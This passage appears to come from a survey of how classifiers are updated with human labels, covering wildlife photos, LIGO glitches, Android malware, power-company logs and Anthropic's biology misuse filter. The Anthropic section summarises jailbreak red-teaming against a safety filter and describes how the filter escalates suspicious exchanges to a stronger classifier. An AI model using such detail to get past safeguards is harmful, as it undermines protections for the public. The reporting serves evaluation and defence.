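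Miao and colleagues simulated the update with stored pictures from 2016 to 2019, which they randomly divided into two "periods". The first had 26 classes, and the second had the same 26 plus 15 new ones. The system flagged about a fifth of the second period's training pictures, roughly 23,000, and received their stored labels. Only about 1,400 of these pictures belonged to the new classes. The rest belonged to known classes but had low scores, so reviewers would have spent most of their time on false alarms.

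After retraining, the classifier averaged 77.2% accuracy over the 41 classes, compared with 75.8% for a conventional classifier trained on human labels for every picture. This average gives a mongoose species with 63 pictures as much weight as waterbuck with 17,938. The updated classifier was 6 to 12 points less accurate than the conventional one on each of the seven most common classes, but made up the difference on rarer species.

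The program also trained on the pictures it had accepted, using its own predictions as labels. It had flagged only 75.7% of the pictures from new classes, so nearly a quarter of them were first labeled as an old class. The program recomputed its labels between rounds of training, which could correct some of these errors.

Miao and colleagues kept 14 further classes out of both periods. They used 80% of those pictures to teach the detector what unfamiliar inputs look like, and the other 20% to test it. Before the update, the detector flagged 90.1% of the test pictures. Afterwards it flagged 82.6%, so the wrong acceptance rate on a fixed set of foreign pictures rose from 9.9% to 17.4% in a single update. The threshold and $T$ changed at the same time, but a looser threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the share of known pictures that the system accepted also fell, from 79.5% to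 72.2%. (The second figure comes from a test set with more classes.)

Miao and colleagues then ran the system live on 623,333 new pictures from the same sites. It flagged 21.3% of them, or about 133,000, for human review. They estimate that one expert needs 200 working days to label a million pictures, so reviewing only the flagged ones would reduce the work from about 125 days to 27. Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 accepted pictures and found 88.6% of the names correct. This suggests that about 56,000 of the 491,000 accepted pictures were misnamed, or between 46,000 and 66,000 allowing for sampling error. The system flagged 24 of the 29 pictures of wild dogs and leopards. The researchers explain how they could use the new labels for another update, but they don't report results from one.

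### Confident mistakes in gravitational-wave data

The LIGO observatories in Livingston, Louisiana, and Hanford, Washington, detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space-time. Short bursts of noise called glitches can hide or imitate a signal. Since 2017, a classifier in the Gravity Spy project has sorted images of glitches into classes, and volunteers have labelled glitches and looked for new kinds. This live loop has been running longer than any other described here.

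*Discovering features in gravitational-wave data* (Soni, Berry and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier update that followed LIGO's third observing run, from April 2019 to March 2020. Experts had noticed that the classifier was putting 12% of Livingston's glitches in the class "None of the Above". Many glitches in the "Scattered Light" class also looked misclassified, because they lasted about a quarter of a second instead of several seconds. Both groups included glitches from a new class, Fast Scattering, which occurs when trains, storms or other disturbances shake the ground.

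The experts chose 400 training examples from glitches that had the right shape and occurred on days with strong ground motion. The old classifier had labelled them all Scattered Light with confidence above 90%, so a detector that flags low confidence would have missed them. The experts found them because they knew what was happening at the site. They also added 630 examples of a second new class, Low-frequency Blips, which the old classifier had confidently labelled as ordinary Blips.

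With the retrained classifier, Fast Scattering became the most common class at Livingston, making up 27% of glitches. In a sample of the run's data, 42% of Livingston's glitches got a new label, compared with 11% at Hanford. In a check, the classifier recognised all 100 Fast Scattering glitches and 79 of 80 Low-frequency Blips. But the team had picked these by much the same rules as the training examples, so the classifier may do worse on less typical glitches.

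The new version also classified about 203,500 Livingston glitches with more than 90% confidence, 19% more than the old version, which classified about 171,600. Both counts exclude "None of the Above". Soni and colleagues inspected samples of the relabelled glitches but don't give an error rate for them.

Volunteers had independently found Fast Scattering, which they called Crown, and collected 265 examples. A classifier trained on their examples instead of the experts' put 14% of the Fast Scattering glitches into the older class. The problem was which examples the volunteers had collected, not how they had labeled them. They had taken 221 from a test run in March 2019, and few of the 265 were loud, so the classifier tended to miss loud Fast Scattering glitches. A clinic could have the same problem if its first approved pictures all come from one patient group.

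In the same update, the team removed "None of the Above" because it confused the classifier. After that, low confidence was supposed to reveal new kinds of glitch, but Wu, Zevin and colleagues (2024) found in *Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy* that the classifier was often very confident when it was wrong. Their replacement for the fourth observing run was still overconfident, but it raised accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9 points to 6.

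Those figures probably overstate the performance of both versions. The test glitches came from the third run, and Wu and colleagues kept only those that the old classifier and the volunteers had both labelled with high confidence. This removed the hardest cases, and none of the remaining glitches belonged to an unknown class. Because of this filter, the old classifier also influenced the labels for its successor, so a mistake it shared with the volunteers could pass to the next version.

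The noise has since changed again. Ferreira, González and Salas (2025), in *Analysis of LIGO glitches*, grouped glitches from the first part of the fourth run without using Gravity Spy's classes. At Livingston, one group of low-frequency glitches grew to nearly 80% of the total in November 2023. *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) tested a related LIGO classifier on kinds of glitch outside its training data, with about 30 examples of each. The classifier performed well on shapes similar to its training examples and poorly on high-frequency noise.

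### Two proposals for new noise classes

In Gravity Spy, volunteers describe a proposed glitch class and collect examples of it, and experts decide whether to add it to the classifier. *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) reports two such decisions.

In November 2024, volunteers proposed a class for glitches that looked like a field of small flames, which they had correctly traced to a fault in a calibration device. The project declined to add the class because nearly all the glitches fell within one hour and engineers had fixed the fault. The class would have had no further examples and could have confused the volunteers and the classifier. The experts will watch in case the glitch comes back.

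The other proposal, Vibration, was for irregular noise lasting one to four seconds. About 90% of the volunteers' Livingston examples coincided with thunderstorms, which will recur, so the project decided to add the class. The decision came six years after volunteers proposed it in May 2019. In the meantime, the classifier mostly put these glitches into two existing classes. The volunteers had suggested three subclasses, which the experts merged because they often occurred within seconds of one another.

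### How many labels a malware classifier needs each month

Android malware changes much faster than the appearance of skin lesions or antelopes. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on apps from 2012, then gave it apps from the following years in date order. Each month the program selected a fixed number of new apps for labelling, retrained, and classified the next month's apps. Without updates, a classifier missed an average of 38% of malicious apps.

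Their program places each app in a space where similar apps lie close together. To choose apps for review, it assumes that its own answer is right and measures how badly the app's position fits that answer. If $d_j$ is the distance to known app $j$ and $m$ is a chosen margin, the main part of the uncertainty score is

$$u(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \in \text{same label}} \max(0,\, d_j - m) \;+ \operatorname*{mean}_{j \in \text{other label}} \max(0,\, 2m - d_j)$$

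Suppose $m$ is 1 and the program classifies two new apps as harmless. The first lies 0.5 from every known harmless app and 2.5 from every malicious one, so its score is 0. The second lies 1.4 from the harmless apps and 1.2 from the malicious ones, so its score is $0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2$. The program sends the second app to an analyst.

The table gives the results for two collections of apps. "Missed" is the share of malicious apps that the classifier called harmless.

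| Labels per month | Missed, July 2013 to 2018 | False alarms | Missed, July 2020 to 2021 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 0.52% | 27.7% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 0.44% | 27.4% | 0.41% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 0.48% | 27.7% | 0.39% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 0.50% | 21.5% | 0.31% |

With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14.1% of malware in the first collection and 40.3% in the second. In the second collection, increasing the labels from 50 to 200 a month hardly changed the share missed.

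Reviewing the most unfamiliar apps wasn't reliably better than reviewing those the classifier was unsure about. With 200 labels a month on the first collection, one simple classifier missed 21.7% of malware when the program chose unfamiliar apps and 14.1% when it chose uncertain ones. A neural network missed 11.8% with unfamiliar apps and 15.9% with uncertain ones. Continuing to train the network worked better than retraining it from scratch each month, which missed 19.7%. Cho and colleagues had found the opposite for photographs when most of the old data was available. Chen and colleagues suspect that continued training helps here because it gives more weight to the few new examples.

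No analysts took part. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and they reflect what those programs concluded later. For the second collection, the researchers used only apps that more than 15 antivirus programs had flagged or that none had. This excluded the apps in between, where an analyst's hardest cases would often fall. Still, human labels seem to be necessary. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier system, DroidEvolver, trained on its own answers, and its errors soon corrupted its training data.

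The replay may also have labeled a larger share of apps than reviewers could in practice. In the first collection, 200 labels covered between 4% and 9% of an average month's apps, depending on the year. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that an average company can review 80 samples a day, while developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store. At those rates, the company would review 0.8% of submitted apps.

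Later work has tried to reduce the need for labels. *ADAPT* (2025) combines a program's own labels with 50 human labels a month, and still describes Chen and colleagues' method as the state of the art for neural networks that choose apps for human labelling. *CITADEL* (2025) also uses unlabelled apps, and criticises earlier work for assuming a steady supply of labels and testing over short periods.

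### Fewer false alarms at a power company

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, studied security systems that learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. New software, devices and users change what is normal, so false alarms build up. Their method, OWAD, compares the scores of old normal examples with those of new examples. If a statistical test finds a difference, OWAD looks for a small set of new examples that, together with some of the old ones, reproduces the new pattern of scores. An analyst labels the new examples, and OWAD trains the system on those labeled normal. It also drops old examples that no longer fit.

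In one replay, Han and colleagues used logs from a supercomputer to compare several ways of updating the detector. They updated it once, in the first period, with labels for at most 30% of the available examples.

| Update | False alarms, first period | Missed anomalies, first period | False alarms, third period | Missed anomalies, third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
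| Retraining on uncertain examples | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| Retraining on the most unusual examples | 1,508 | 552 | 3,237 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

Retraining on the most unusual examples cut false alarms by 37% in the first period, but the detector missed four times as many anomalies as it did before the update. OWAD reduced false alarms by about as much and missed slightly fewer anomalies than the original detector. Updating early also helped. When Han and colleagues waited until the second period to update, OWAD's F-score in the third was below 0.45, compared with about 0.65 when they updated earlier.

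They then tried OWAD at a large Chinese electricity company, on logs from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks in 2021 and 2022. The company's analysts labelled the alerts. For three devices, they report the number of false alarms with and without an update in week 9.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
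| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update removed 91% of the false alarms on device B and 97% on device C. On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold over the 18 weeks, but the statistical test detected no shift. False-alarm counts don't show whether the updated detector missed more attacks, since a detector that accepted everything would have no false alarms. The supercomputer results are somewhat reassuring on this point, but they come from a different system.

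### Deliberately loosening a misuse filter

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to the classifier that catches dangerous biology requests to the model Fable 5. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology requests, because Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic and preferred to turn away many legitimate users at first.

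Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model. Users can now get answers to far more questions about symptoms or lab results, while the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

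Because the experts commented on rules, the update was more like revising a scope statement than approving individual requests. The acceptance region grew a great deal, but Anthropic decided on the change as a whole.

In the announcement, Anthropic reports checking that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no rate, so the reduction in blocking could include harmful requests that the old version caught. For example, if the old version blocked 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, blocking would fall by 85% whether the new version let through 8,500 harmless requests or 8,490 harmless requests and all 10 harmful ones.

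*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Anthropic filter refuses 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier version. Some of these refusals were presumably justified, so neither figure is a pure false-alarm rate. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past the filter, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The improvement can't be credited to new labels alone, because the developers changed the design as well as the training. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a check that takes little compute now screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

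### Comparing live use with replayed data

| Loop | Live or replayed | Reviewers and labels | Updates | Boundary drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife pictures (Miao and colleagues) | Replayed update, then a live run | About 23,000 stored labels; two experts checked 1,000 live answers | One | Measured for one update: acceptance of foreign pictures rose from 9.9% to 17.4% |
| LIGO noise (Soni and colleagues) | Live | Experts chose 1,030 examples of new classes; volunteers chose 265 | Class list went from 20 to 22 to 23 | No measurement over successive versions |
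| Android malware (Chen and colleagues) | Replayed | Simulated analysts, 50 to 400 labels a month | Monthly for five and a half years in the longer test | No fixed test set |
| Security logs (Han and colleagues) | Replayed, then a field trial | Stored labels; company analysts in the trial | Up to ten in replay; one in the trial results above | New test set for each replayed update |
| Biology requests (Anthropic) | Live | Experts commented on the rules; no label count given | One | No rate given for harmful requests accepted |

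Replayed data have a label for every input, so researchers can count the mistakes that nobody would have reviewed in live use. They can also run several methods on the same inputs, as Han and colleagues did with the supercomputer logs. A live team needs an audit to count unreviewed mistakes. The wildlife audit found 88.6% of accepted answers correct, compared with 90.2% in the replay. With 1,000 pictures, a gap that small could be chance, so the replay predicted live accuracy well.

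That was a fairly easy prediction, because the live pictures came from the same sites. The replay's two periods also came from randomly splitting one set of pictures, so the list of species changed between them but the seasons and the condition of the cameras didn't. Chen and colleagues' replay is more realistic in this respect because it follows the order in which apps appeared.

Replay also makes simulated reviewers faster and better informed than real ones. A simulated analyst in 2014 gives the verdict that antivirus companies reached later, at no cost and without delay, whereas Gravity Spy took six years to decide on Vibration. Replay also can't show how inputs change in response to an update. Malware writers may change their code once a retrained classifier starts to catch it, but the apps in a 2014 archive don't change.

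None of these studies tracked a fixed set of out-of-distribution inputs (a sentinel set) through several updates. Han and colleagues replayed ten successive updates, but they tested each version on data from its own period, so a change in the results could come from either the new data or the update. The 14 classes that Miao and colleagues held back come closest to a sentinel set, though the researchers had trained the detector on other pictures of the same classes.

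Measuring drift in a replay would take little computation and no new labels. Chen and colleagues could have kept 300 malicious apps from 2012 as a sentinel set and run all 66 monthly versions of the classifier on them, which is fewer than 20,000 classifications.
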